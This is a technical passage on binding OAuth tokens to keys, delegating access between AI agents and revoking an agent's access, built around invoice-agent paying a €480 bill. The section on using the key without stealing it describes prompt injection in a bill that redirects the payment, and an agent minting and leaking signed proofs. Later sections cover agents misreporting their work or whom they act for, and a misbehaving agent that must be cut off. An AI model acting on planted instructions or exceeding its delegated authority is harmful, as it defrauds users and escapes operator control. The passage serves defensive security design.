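*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) moves the proof from the connection into the request. DPoP is designed mainly for programs that can't easily use mutual TLS. Invoice-agent generates its own key pair and needs no certificate. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token's cnf claim, under the name jkt.

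For each request, invoice-agent signs a small JWT and sends it in an extra header alongside the token. The header of this JWT has the type "dpop+jwt", the signature algorithm and the public key. For the €480 payment, its claims could be as follows, with the hash shortened:

```
{"jti":"e9Xb41rTq0sLw7Zc",
 "htm":"POST",
 "htu":"https://api.payments.example/payments",
 "iat":1796464860,
 "ath":"mN3v...",
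 "nonce":"k81-Ty"}
```

The htm claim gives the HTTP method, and the htu claim gives the address without any query string. The ath claim is a hash of the access token, which prevents a thief from using the proof with another token. If the payments service uses nonces, the proof must also include a nonce claim, an unpredictable value that the service recently supplied.

The payments service verifies the signature with the public key in the proof. Trusting a key that arrives with a token is normally a serious mistake, as the Authlib flaw showed, but it's safe here because the service also compares the key's hash with the one in the access token, which the authorization server signed. The service then checks that the proof's other claims match the request and that the proof is recent.

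The proof doesn't include the €480 amount or the supplier's account, because a basic DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body. TLS normally protects the body in transit, but an attacker who controls a proxy that decrypts the request could change the amount to €4,800 without invalidating the proof. A thief who copies both the token and a fresh proof could also attach them to a different payment order. Fett and colleagues left out the body to keep DPoP simple. Developers can add a hash of the body to the proof, but this helps only if the payments service checks the hash.

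To stop someone from using a proof twice, the service can store each jti until the proof is too old to accept. This is difficult when many machines handle requests without sharing records. The order also needs its own unique number to prevent a double payment when invoice-agent retries after a broken connection, because each retry should use a new proof with a new jti.

Without nonces, someone who controls the agent can also make proofs in advance by writing a future time in iat. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who makes proofs on a work computer and uses them later on another machine. The ath claim limits the damage, because nobody can make a proof for an access token that doesn't exist yet. A service that issues nonces controls how long a proof stays useful.

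Binding an access token to a key protects it only if the service checks the binding. A payments service that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token, since services normally ignore claims they don't recognise. DPoP can still protect a public client's refresh token, because the authorization server checks that token's binding.

### WIMSE proof tokens

A DPoP key has no name attached, whereas the IETF's WIMSE group starts with workload identity. Its *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) defines a Workload Identity Token, a signed token that links an agent's name to a public key. The token does roughly the same job as a certificate, but it is sent in the request and can pass through proxies.

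The agent proves it has the matching private key by signing a second JWT, the Workload Proof Token. The sample token in *Workload Proof Token (WPT)* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2025) contains the destination, an expiry time, a unique ID, and hashes of the identity token and the access token. A proof token can also include hashes of other tokens in the request. The sample has no hash of the body, so it wouldn't protect the €480 either.

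The payments service can use these tokens to identify the sender as invoice-agent and determine which organisation vouches for that name. It should also check that the access token belongs to that agent. Otherwise, another workload with its own valid identity could sign a proof for a stolen token.

*WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) had a new version in August but is still an Internet-Draft. It therefore suits a company that controls both ends of the connection better than a payments service with thousands of outside customers.

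### Signing the payment order

HTTP Message Signatures, standardised in 2024 as RFC 9421, can cover the payment itself. The sender chooses parts of the request, writes them out in a fixed form and signs the result. For Alice's payment, invoice-agent might sign this text, again with long values shortened:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": api.payments.example
"@path": /payments
"content-digest": sha-256=:X48E...:
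"authorization": Bearer eyJh...
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "content-digest" "authorization");created=1796464860;
  keyid="invoice-agent-1"
```

The line breaks in the last entry are only for readability. The content digest is a hash of the body, which contains the amount and the supplier's account number. The payments service hashes the body it received, compares the result with the digest, and then checks the signature. If a proxy changes €480 to €4,800, the hashes no longer match. A thief who copies the whole signed request can only repeat the same order, and the payments service will detect the repeat by the order's unique number.

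A signature protects only the parts of the request that the sender signs. The payments service must therefore require a minimum set of signed parts, because a valid signature over the method alone doesn't show that the payment details are unaltered. Kasselman and colleagues describe a WIMSE profile that requires the sender to sign the method, the request target, the content digest and the identity token. They warn that the request target normally covers only the path and query. If the sender doesn't also sign the server's name, the signature might be valid at another server.

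The standard also doesn't tie a token to a key by itself. The payments service needs a record of which key belongs to invoice-agent and must refuse the token without a signature from that key. Proxies can also make the signature fail by making a harmless change to a signed header.

Web crawlers and browsing agents use the same standard to identify themselves to websites. In a scheme called Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes its public keys on its domain, and each request includes that domain and a signature. The website fetches the key and uses it to check the signature. Cloudflare began supporting these signatures in 2025, and OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's browsing agent.

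Signing requests is much better than relying on the name a crawler gives itself, which anyone can copy. It also lets websites recognise an unfamiliar agent without a client certificate. But the signature shows only which operator sent the request, not which user it was for or whether that user approved it. Crawlers often sign little more than the website's name and their own domain, which is enough for reading public pages but far too little for a payment.

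### Binding to a single connection

Krishnan and colleagues go back to TLS and use its exporter, which gives both ends a value unique to their connection. Invoice-agent and the payments service each compute

ekm = TLS-Exporter("EXPORTER-oauth-tls-session-bound", "", 32)

Invoice-agent then uses its certificate's private key to sign a JWT that contains the time, ekm and the hash of its access token. The service compares ekm with its own value. If a thief copies the access token and this JWT to another connection, the values differ and the service refuses the request.

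Invoice-agent can reuse the proof for every request with the same token on that connection. If a task passes through three agents that each make 200 requests, this method needs three signatures instead of DPoP's 600. The saving probably matters for busy services, but hardly matters for an agent that waits several seconds for each answer from its model.

The method proposed by Krishnan and colleagues does not stop a thief who has stolen both the token and the certificate's private key. The thief can open a new connection, compute a new ekm and sign a new proof, because the token contains the certificate's thumbprint and the exporter label, not the value for one connection. A thief needs the same two things to defeat RFC 8705, so the method seems to add little security over that standard. Krishnan and colleagues say it is stronger than DPoP because a thief with a DPoP token and its key can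 use them from anywhere, but that objection also applies to their own method.

A better argument for binding tokens to TLS keys is that a separate process can hold the TLS key, whereas programs often keep a DPoP key next to the tokens, so one leak exposes both. Developers can also keep a DPoP key in a separate process, but DPoP doesn't require it.

The method doesn't work through a distant proxy, because the payments service would have to rely on the proxy to report ekm correctly. It is also described only in an individual Internet-Draft.

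### Which method to use

| Method | What a thief needs besides the token | Works when TLS ends at a proxy | What the agent signs in each request | What the server must remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Nothing | Yes | Nothing | Nothing, and it can't detect theft from the token |
| Certificate-bound token | The certificate's private key | Only if the proxy passes on the certificate securely | Nothing; TLS protects the data in transit | Nothing |
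| DPoP | The private key, or a fresh proof for the same address | Yes, if the application knows the original address | Method, address and token hash | Each jti until the proof is too old |
| WIMSE proof token | The workload's private key, or a fresh proof | Yes | Destination and token hashes | Each jti until the proof expires |
| HTTP Message Signatures | The private key, if the service requires a signature from the token's owner | Yes, unless the proxy changes a signed part | Whatever the sender selects, including the body | Recent signatures or nonces |
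| Connection-bound token | The certificate's private key | No, unless the proxy is right beside the service | Normally nothing new; one proof covers the token and the connection | Nothing, unless proofs have a jti |

Certificate-bound tokens are probably the best choice for agents that connect directly to a service, since they need no extra signature and rely on TLS for replay protection. DPoP is better when a proxy sits between the agent and the service or when the agent has no certificate. Both are finished standards, and Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend using one of them. For a payment, it makes sense to sign the request body as well, because a changed account number can do as much harm as a stolen token.

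### Using the key without stealing it

All of these methods assume that the attacker is outside the agent. Fett and colleagues say that DPoP's security is no longer guaranteed once an attacker can run code inside the client. Even if the key is in hardware and can't be copied, the attacker can request new proofs while the client is online. The attacker may also be able to start a new OAuth login from inside the client and tie the resulting tokens to a different key, one the attacker holds.

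Prompt injection doesn't require the attacker to run code. If the fraudster's line in the bill leads the model to choose his account number, invoice-agent's program makes a correct proof for that payment. A signature over the body would only protect the fraudster's account number from changes. Stopping a permitted but unwanted payment requires other controls.

Proof of possession still makes the attack harder. If a planted instruction leaks the token, the fraudster can't use it from his own machine. He has to work through invoice-agent, where the operator can limit the tools, record the calls and shut the program down.

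This advantage disappears if the agent can get a signature on any text it chooses. A model with a command tool could then produce a batch of proofs and send them out with the token. The gateway should therefore build each proof itself from the request it is about to send, and never return the proof to the agent.

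## Delegation from user to agent to agent

If a token is tied to invoice-agent's private key, no other program can use it without that key, even one helping invoice-agent. Suppose supplier-check needs access to Alice's account at the payments service to compare the account number on the bill with her saved payees. Invoice-agent could share its token and key, but supplier-check could then make payments too. It's safer for supplier-check to get its own token, which allows it only to read the list of payees and shows that it is acting for Alice.

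### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) distinguishes two kinds of access that such a token can give. With impersonation, the token identifies only Alice, and the payments service can't tell supplier-check from her. With delegation, supplier-check keeps its own identity and the token names both.

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Identities in the token | Alice | Alice as subject, supplier-check as actor |
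| What the payments service can log | Alice read her payees | Supplier-check read Alice's payees for her |
| Can the service block supplier-check but not Alice? | No | Yes |

An impersonation token is still better than Alice's password, because it can have a narrow scope and a short lifetime. Many access tokens fall between the two columns. Their client_id claim would identify supplier-check, but it can hold only one program's identifier, so the token would not show that invoice-agent had passed on the work.

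### Exchanging one token for another

Assume that both agents have registered with login.payments.example, the payments service's authorization server. Invoice-agent calls supplier-check with a token that has Alice as its subject, invoice-agent as its actor and supplier-check as its audience. Supplier-check can't use this token at the payments service, which would reject the audience. It therefore asks the authorization server for a new one. The request looks roughly like this, with the tokens shortened and the web encoding left out:

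```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.payments.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=eyJhbGci...
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=eyJraWQi...
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&resource=https://api.payments.example
&scope=payees.read
```

The subject token is the one that supplier-check received from invoice-agent, and it establishes whom the request is for. The actor token is a JWT that identifies supplier-check, the program that will use the new token. The authorization server then does the following:

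1. It authenticates supplier-check as a client.
2. It validates both tokens.
3. It decides whether supplier-check may act for Alice. The subject token can help here with a may_act claim, which names a party that is allowed to become the actor.
4. It issues a token for the payments service.

Jones and colleagues let operators skip step 1, but warn that anyone who steals a token could then exchange it for others. If all goes well, the new token contains these claims:

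```
{"iss":"https://login.payments.example",
 "sub":"alice-7291",
 "aud":"https://api.payments.example",
 "client_id":"supplier-check",
 "scope":"payees.read",
 "iat":1796464830,
 "exp":1796464890,
 "jti":"h3Vn8c",
 "act":{"sub":"supplier-check",
        "act":{"sub":"invoice-agent"}}}
```

The outer act claim identifies the current actor, supplier-check. The claim nested inside it identifies invoice-agent, which acted earlier. If supplier-check passed part of the work to a third agent, the next exchange would identify that agent in the outer act claim and nest the other two one level deeper.

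### Why earlier actors don't affect access

Under RFC 8693, the payments service must base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose the payments service has stopped trusting invoice-agent after a break-in. It can refuse invoice-agent's own requests, but if it follows the standard, it can't use invoice-agent's presence further down the chain as a reason to refuse supplier-check's request. An agent that the service would refuse can therefore still get information from it through a more trusted agent.

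The authorization server is better placed to prevent this. When supplier-check requested the exchange, the subject token still listed invoice-agent as the current actor, so the server could have refused, but only if it had already been informed of the problem. The nested claims are still useful in logs, where an investigator can use them to trace a request for Alice's payees back to invoice-agent.

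The nested act claims can record the chain of delegation, but they are optional. The authorization server decides whether to include them, and a client that sends no actor token gets an impersonation token. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes another token format for agents, goes too far in arguing that token exchange produces a new token with no record of the original chain. Still, even a full chain is only the server's account of what happened, since invoice-agent and supplier-check don't sign their own entries. The standard also leaves some details open, such as whether an agent that exchanges a token twice in a row should appear twice.

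### Authority should only shrink

An agent should never be able to pass on more authority than it has. If S stands for the set of things a party may do, then

S(supplier-check) ⊆ S(invoice-agent) ⊆ S(Alice)

Alice can do anything with her account. She might give invoice-agent only payments.create and payees.read, and invoice-agent might pass only payees.read to another agent. Spending limits and expiry times should likewise stay the same or become stricter with each delegation.

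With token exchange, the authorization server can enforce the rule by comparing the requested scope with the subject token's scope. RFC 8693 recommends scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, but it doesn't require this comparison. In one of its examples, the new token expires about 50 minutes after the subject token.

A client can also request too much access by accident, because a request that lists several scopes and several services asks for every scope at every service. If Supplier-check needs payees.read at the payments service and credit.read at a credit agency, it should make two requests, since a combined request would ask for both scopes at both services.

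Comparing scopes can be difficult because each service defines what its scope names mean. A server can't determine from the names alone whether "payments.view" is narrower than "account.read".

Narrow permissions also don't limit an agent's influence over other agents. Supplier-check can't pay anyone, but it can report that the fraudster's account is genuine, and invoice-agent may then use its own wider permission to pay him.

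### Narrowing a token without a server

An agent that starts many short-lived helpers may not want to contact an authorization server for each one, but it can't narrow a signed JWT by editing it. In 2014 Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons, which let whoever holds a token add restrictions to it. The issuer starts with a secret key k and a token identifier, id, and computes a tag:

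t₀ = HMAC(k, id)

Invoice-agent receives id and t₀. Before it passes the token on, it adds a condition c₁, such as "scope = payees.read", and uses the old tag as the key for a new one:

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁)

Supplier-check receives id, c₁ and t₁. It can add a further condition c₂, such as "expires at 10:02", in the same way:

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, c₂)

The payments service has k, so it can recompute the tags in order, compare the last one with t₂ and check that the request meets both conditions. Supplier-check can't remove c₁ without t₀, and nobody knows a practical way to compute t₀ from t₁.

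Prakash points out that every service that checks a macaroon needs k and could therefore forge one. This may be acceptable inside a company, but not between companies that distrust each other. Prakash reports that researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed macaroon-based delegation tokens for agents but have not released an implementation.

Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs a first block of permissions together with a fresh public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. The holder can use that key to sign a second block with more restrictions and another fresh public key, and so on. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole chain without being able to forge it. The blocks can contain rules in a small query language, for example to limit which tools an agent may call.

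These formats prevent an agent from removing a restriction but don't require it to add one. Invoice-agent could pass on its token unchanged without the issuer detecting it. An authorization server can refuse such a request, or at least log it. For access to a bank account, this control is probably worth the extra call to the server. Holder-side narrowing makes more sense for helpers that perform many small, low-risk tasks.

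### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's proposal, the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), uses a signed JWT for a single call and a Biscuit token for a chain of agents. The Biscuit token's first block sets the scope, budget, expiry time and maximum number of delegations, which is three by default. Each delegating agent then adds a block that names the next agent, narrows the permissions and gives a reason. The last agent may add a completion block with the cost and a hash of its result.

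Prakash wrote versions in Rust and Python and tested them on a laptop.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking a single-call token | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Size of a single-call token | 356 bytes |
| Checking a chain with five delegations | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Size of that chain | 2,448 bytes in Rust, 2,196 bytes in Python |
| Time added to one MCP call | 0.22 ms for a single-call token, 0.18 ms for a chain |
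| Time added to a task with two calls to a language model | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms, or 0.086% |

The last result comes from only ten runs, and the MCP test ran entirely on the laptop, so it excluded network delays. Still, the tests make it fairly clear that checking signatures takes negligible time compared with running a model. Prakash didn't time token exchange, so the tests don't show that AIP has a practical advantage over it. Even if an exchange took 50 ms, it would add less than 2% to a task of this length.

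Prakash also tried six attacks 100 times each. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, plain signed JWTs rejected 400, and a system without authentication rejected none. The JWTs failed to stop agents from delegating too many times or leaving the reason blank, but these are breaches of AIP's own rules, which ordinary JWTs don't have. Repeating each attack also adds little, because a signature check that works once will normally work again. The test is useful for checking that AIP meets six of its own requirements, but it gives little evidence of how AIP would withstand an inventive attacker.

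Some of the rules are also weaker than they appear. A dishonest agent can satisfy the rule about reasons by writing any text. The budget is a limit written into the token, but the software that checks the token doesn't add up what the agent has spent. An agent with a limit of €480 could therefore pay the bill several times unless the payments service keeps its own running total. AIP doesn't stop a thief from reusing a stolen token before it expires, and Prakash treats harmful use of permitted tools as something the token isn't meant to prevent.

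### Checking the delegation at each request

A signed token reflects the facts at the time it was issued or narrowed. In *Overlaying Governance*, Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li (2026) consider this a poor fit for agents, which may choose actions that nobody listed beforehand. They propose treating delegation more like a contract, with conditions that software checks whenever the agent acts.

Their framework stores delegations in a graph of relationships, alongside a company's existing access rules. The graph might record that Alice owns an account, that the account contains a list of payees, that Alice has delegated to invoice-agent and that invoice-agent has delegated to supplier-check. When supplier-check asks for the list, the decision is roughly

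allow = (Alice may read the list) AND (a valid chain links Alice to supplier-check) AND (every scope in the chain covers the list)

Each link can have a condition, such as "only from the company's network" or "for the next ten seconds". The company doesn't have to rewrite its existing rules, because the framework adds its checks on top of them. Supplier-check loses access to the list as soon as Alice does.

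Ibrahim and Li build on OpenFGA, an open-source system modelled on the one Google uses to decide who may open which file. They support the design with formal proofs and with speed tests on large artificial graphs. These tests can't show whether a real company could keep its graph accurate as it adds and removes agents.

Their criticism of fixed tokens applies mostly to self-contained JWTs. If the payments service looks up an opaque token at each request, the authorization server can take new facts into account too. The graph also works best when all the services consult the same one. Sharing a graph is realistic inside a company, but the payments service is unlikely to rely on one run by Alice's firm to decide who may use its systems.

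### Transaction tokens inside one service

The chain continues inside the payments service. A large service may pass a payment through a gateway, a fraud check, a ledger and a program that sends receipts. If they all receive invoice-agent's access token, an attacker who breaks into any of them can steal the token. They also need a reliable way to check which payment the agent originally ordered.

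Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose that the gateway exchange the access token for a short-lived JWT that is valid only inside the service. Alice's payment could produce these claims:

```
{"aud":"payments.example",
 "txn":"97c1f0e2",
 "sub":"alice-7291",
 "scope":"pay.supplier",
 "req_wl":"gateway.payments.example",
 "tctx":{"amount":"480.00","currency":"EUR",
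         "payee":"supplier-33"},
 "iat":1796464861,
 "exp":1796464921}
```

The txn claim is a unique number for the transaction, req_wl identifies the workload that requested the token, and tctx holds details that must not change along the way. Each program passes on the token unchanged. If an attacker takes over the fraud check and changes the order to €4,800, the ledger can detect the change if it compares the order with tctx.

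Unlike RFC 8693, the draft requires the server that issues transaction tokens to ensure that the new scope is no wider than the old one. If the server can't determine the old scope, it must refuse the request instead of treating the scope as unlimited. It may replace a transaction token with a narrower one, but it must keep the same subject and transaction number.

Transaction tokens don't prevent replay by themselves, so a thief inside the service could reuse one until it expires. A program can reject repeated txn values, but doing so across many machines is as hard as it is for the jti check in DPoP. A replacement token must preserve the list of workloads that requested the earlier tokens, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues don't define how.

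The OAuth working group had agreed on the text by August 2026 and planned to submit it for approval in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), a separate Internet-Draft, describes how an agent can obtain such a token for itself or on behalf of someone else.

### Crossing from one organisation to another

So far, both agents have used the same authorization server. Now suppose that supplier-check belongs to another company, whose server doesn't know Alice, and that Alice's firm has an authorization server of its own. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine token exchange with the JWT grant for this case:

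1. Invoice-agent finds the address of supplier-check's authorization server.
2. It sends its current token to the server at Alice's firm and asks for a grant that the other server will accept.
3. The firm's server checks the request and returns a signed JWT with the other server as its audience.
4. Invoice-agent presents this JWT to supplier-check's authorization server.
5. That server verifies the signature, works out which of its accounts belongs to Alice, and issues its own access token.
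6. Invoice-agent uses the access token to call supplier-check.

The JWT in step 3 should have only one audience. If it had two, supplier-check's server could present it to the other and get access there in Alice's name. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also advise the server in step 5 not to issue refresh tokens, because invoice-agent could use them to keep access after Alice's firm had ended it.

Step 5 depends on an agreement between the organisations, because Supplier-check's company must already trust the firm's public key and accept the firm's authority to vouch for Alice. Setting this up takes modest effort for two businesses that regularly work together. It's much harder when an agent finds a useful service on its own, because the two organisations may never have had any contact.

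The servers may also change, add or remove claims at each crossing. They may have to, since Alice can have different account names in different places, and her firm may not want to share everything it knows about her. But the specification doesn't define a format for these claims, so two companies can both follow it and still disagree about what a scope or an actor claim means.

By August 2026, the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues had reached the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication. According to the IETF's summary, it has many implementations, including the identity server Keycloak 26.5.

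### The identity assertion grant

Outside services that let employees log in through their company's identity provider already trust that provider. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) extends that trust to agents.

When Alice logs in to invoice-agent through her company's identity provider, the agent receives an ID token. It exchanges this token for a grant addressed to supplier-check's authorization server, which accepts the grant and issues an access token. As with MCP's extension for companies, an administrator, rather than Alice, approves the connection in advance. Here the approval covers a specific set of scopes. The authorization server can still refuse the grant or give less access.

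Before the method can be used, the identity provider and supplier-check's server must both recognise invoice-agent, and that server must trust the identity provider for this purpose as well as for logins. In the draft's example for AI agents, the grant lasts a few minutes at most, but the access token lasts 24 hours. If a company copied these lifetimes and then stopped issuing grants to a misbehaving agent, the agent could still have access for up to 24 hours.

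The grant identifies the client that will use it, but the act claim is optional, so earlier agents may disappear from the record at this point. The grant also covers only the first hop. Supplier-check has an access token from invoice-agent, not Alice's ID token, so it can't repeat the process to reach a credit agency. *Identity Continuation Assertion* (2026) proposes a new kind of input for these later hops. In its example, the user logs in only once, and an expenses app calls an expenses service, which calls a travel service, which calls a booking service.

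### Rival formats for the same chain

By mid-2026 several Internet-Drafts had proposed ways to fill the gaps in the act claim. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that OAuth has no consistent way to describe actors across grants, access tokens and transaction tokens, and no standard way to label an actor as an AI agent rather than, for example, an ordinary program.

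OAuth 2.0 lacks common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors through repeated token exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles to address this. The profiles differ in whether the chain is declared or verified, and in whether it shows all the actors, some of them or only the current one.

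*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines existing extensions to cover agents that act on behalf of users, including evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several hops. Another draft, *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026), shows how to use a transaction token as the starting point for access to another organisation.

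These drafts overlap, and a service that supports one won't necessarily support another. One draft alone contains six profiles, so two companies using it could easily make different choices. A developer who needs delegation now should probably use RFC 8693, a finished standard, with act claims and agree on the remaining details with each partner.

### What an agent can leave out

A delegation chain includes only the steps reported to the authorization server. Supplier-check can't easily add a false actor to its token, because the server checks the actor's identity. But supplier-check can copy Alice's payees and send them to another program without exchanging any token, and that program won't appear in an act claim. Supplier-check can also use its token for a purpose unrelated to Alice's bill, as long as the request fits the scope.

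The transaction token draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues lets a workload that starts a task by itself identify the user in unsigned JSON, so the workload could misstate whom it is working for. If the issuing server accepts any name, one compromised workload can act for every customer. The server needs rules about which workloads may start transactions for which users, and the draft leaves them to each operator.

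Signatures from each agent, as in AIP, make it harder for an agent to deny what it reported, but the report can still be false. An AIP completion block is the agent's own account of its work unless the delegating agent or an outside party checks the result and adds a signature.

### What the chain reveals

A complete and accurate chain can harm privacy. If supplier-check asks a credit agency about the supplier, the agency could learn from the nested claims that Alice's firm is looking into that company. Over many requests, it could learn which firms deal with each other and which agents they use. Jones and colleagues recommend putting as little personal data as possible in tokens and using pseudonyms where they are enough.

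Prasad and colleagues' profiles allow a token to hide some or all of the earlier actors. This suits a credit agency, which mainly needs to know that supplier-check is allowed to make the request. But if something goes wrong, the agency won't be able to trace the request to Alice from its own logs. An investigator would have to get the missing records from each authorization server in the chain, and might fail if even one organisation had kept no records or refused to share them.

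## Withdrawing access and stopping an agent

Suppose Alice checks on invoice-agent at 10:10 and finds it sending the payments service two requests a second that have nothing to do with her bill. She wants to end its access and any access it has passed on to supplier-check. OAuth and related OpenID standards offer four ways to end access, which differ mainly in how long the agent can keep acting after she decides to stop it.

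### Four ways to end access

Expiry is the simplest way to withdraw access because nobody has to send a message. The token stops working at its exp time, plus any leeway the service allows for clock differences. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that tokens for most agents expire within minutes. Its contributors have seen tokens in production that last four months, long enough for an agent making two calls a second to make about 21 million calls.

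The second way is to cancel the token early. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009), define an address at the authorization server where a client can cancel its own tokens. Without the client's login details, the request looks like this:

```
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: login.payments.example

token=8xLOxBtZp8&token_type_hint=refresh_token
```

The server checks that it issued the token to the client making the request, so Alice can't use this address herself. Invoice-agent's operator can send the request with the program's credentials. Alice would normally go to a page on the server's website that lists connected programs.

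If the operator sends the refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, provided it supports that. If the operator sends an access token, the server may leave the refresh token active, and invoice-agent can use it to get a new access token seconds later. The server also reports success when it doesn't recognise the token, so a success code doesn't prove that the operator cancelled a working one.

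The third method is lookup, or introspection, which services already need for opaque tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) specifies the exchange. For a cancelled token, the authorization server returns only `{"active": false}`, without a reason. The payments service can look up JWTs too, so it could check signatures on its own machines for routine reads and contact the server only before a payment. It may save (cache) each answer for a short time to reduce the load.

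The fourth method is for the authorization server to notify the payments service. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework specifies how two organisations set up a stream of signed security notices, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what the notices mean. The final versions came out in September 2025, after more than six years of work, according to Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* The server can push notices to the service, or the service can collect them at intervals. A notice about Alice's decision could contain:

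```
{"iss":"https://login.payments.example",
 "aud":"https://api.payments.example",
 "jti":"c41f9a",
 "iat":1796465403,
 "sub_id":{"format":"opaque","id":"session-31"},
 "events":{
  "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked":
   {"event_timestamp":1796465400}}}
```

The event_timestamp is when access ended, and iat is when the server made the notice, here three seconds later. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) includes a sample notice with a gap of 168 seconds. That is only an illustration, but the format allows for notices that arrive late. If the sub_id named only Alice, the service might end her own sessions as well as invoice-agent's.

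The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers notices about revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that break company rules, but doesn't require products to support all three, so an operator should check that a service acts on session-revoked notices in particular.

### From the decision to the first refused call

If the payments service receives notices and also saves lookup answers, Alice's decision takes effect roughly as follows:

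1. At 10:10:00 Alice clicks "disconnect" next to invoice-agent's name on the authorization server's website.
2. The server cancels her grant and the refresh token. If it runs on many machines, some of them may get the change later than others.
3. The server signs a session-revoked notice and sends it to the payments service.
4. The payments service checks the signature, finds the matching session and passes the change to all its machines, which delete their saved answers.
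5. Invoice-agent sends its next request with the old token. The machine that receives it refuses with HTTP code 401.
6. Invoice-agent's program tries its refresh token, and the authorization server refuses that as well.

A well-behaved OAuth client then asks the user to log in again. Alice may get a consent request from invoice-agent just after disconnecting it, and if she approves the request out of habit, the agent regains access. The authorization server should therefore let her block a program as well as cancel its current grant.

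The standards don't limit how long steps 2 to 4 can take. Under RFC 7009, implementers should keep the delay between the server's machines small. Kasselman and colleagues require services to enforce a withdrawal "without undue delay" and to stop using saved decisions once a notice arrives, but they don't specify a maximum delay. An operator could measure the delay by comparing event_timestamp with the time of the first refusal. Nobody appears to have published such measurements for agents.

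The delay before anyone decides to revoke access can be far longer than the delay in delivering the notice. In the Drift theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens twelve days after the attackers began using them, so faster notices would have made almost no difference.

### How many calls get through

If an agent makes r calls a second and the withdrawal takes D seconds to reach the service, the number of calls that get through is at most

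N = r × D

The agent invoice-agent makes 2 calls per second (r = 2). If Alice withdraws its one-hour token after 10 minutes, the token has 3,000 seconds left, which allows 6,000 more calls if the payments service checks only the signature and the expiry time.

| Method | Calls after withdrawal | Requests to the authorization server per hour | If that server fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, checked locally | 6,000 | 1 | The agent works until the token expires |
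| Five-minute token, checked locally | Up to 600 | 12 | The agent stops within 5 minutes |
| Lookup with a 10-second cache | Up to 20 | 360 | The agent stops within 10 seconds |
| Lookup for every call | None, once the server has the change | 7,200 | The agent stops at once |
| One-hour token with pushed notices | 2 for each second of delay | 1, plus the notices | The agent keeps working, and no notices arrive |

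These numbers leave out clock leeway. A service that accepts tokens for two minutes after they expire allows another 240 calls in the first two rows. The cache figure also assumes that all the service's machines share one cache. If each machine has its own, the limit on calls stays the same but the number of lookups rises.

The load is trivial for one agent. For 10,000 such agents, checking every call with the authorization server takes 20,000 requests a second. A 10-second cache reduces this to 1,000, and five-minute tokens need only about 33 renewals a second. The server also becomes a single point of failure, because an outage stops every agent that depends on it.

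Pushed notices put little load on the server, but if one is lost, the payments service keeps accepting the revoked token. They work best with short-lived tokens, which limit the damage by expiring soon.

The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm, since 600 requests to read a list may matter less than one payment. For payments, a service can limit how many times a token works. If Alice's token allows only one payment, it can't be used for a second, even if withdrawing the token is slow, but the service has to count the token's uses across all its machines.

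### What supplier-check keeps

By the time Alice clicks "disconnect", supplier-check may have several credentials, and her decision affects them differently.

| Supplier-check's credential | After Alice withdraws her grant |
|---|---|
| Token from an exchange at login.payments.example | Ends early only if the server linked it to her grant and the payments service learns of the change |
| Narrowed macaroon or Biscuit | Works until it expires, unless the payments service blocks the original token's identifier |
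| Token from another company's authorization server | Normally works until it expires |
| Its own token for the public company register | Keeps working, as it should, because it never depended on Alice |
| An API key | Works until someone cancels the key |

The first row is the least certain. RFC 7009 extends revocation to tokens "based on the same authorization grant", but it predates token exchange and doesn't specify whether an exchanged token counts. The token exchange standard leaves this to each implementation. If login.payments.example kept no record linking the two tokens, supplier-check can keep reading Alice's payees after invoice-agent has lost its access. The token in the earlier example lasted 60 seconds, which would limit supplier-check to 120 calls.

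Narrowed tokens are harder to trace because an agent can make them without contacting a server. However, every narrowed copy carries the identifier of the original, so the payments service can block all of them with one entry in a list. The service still needs a way to learn which identifier to block.

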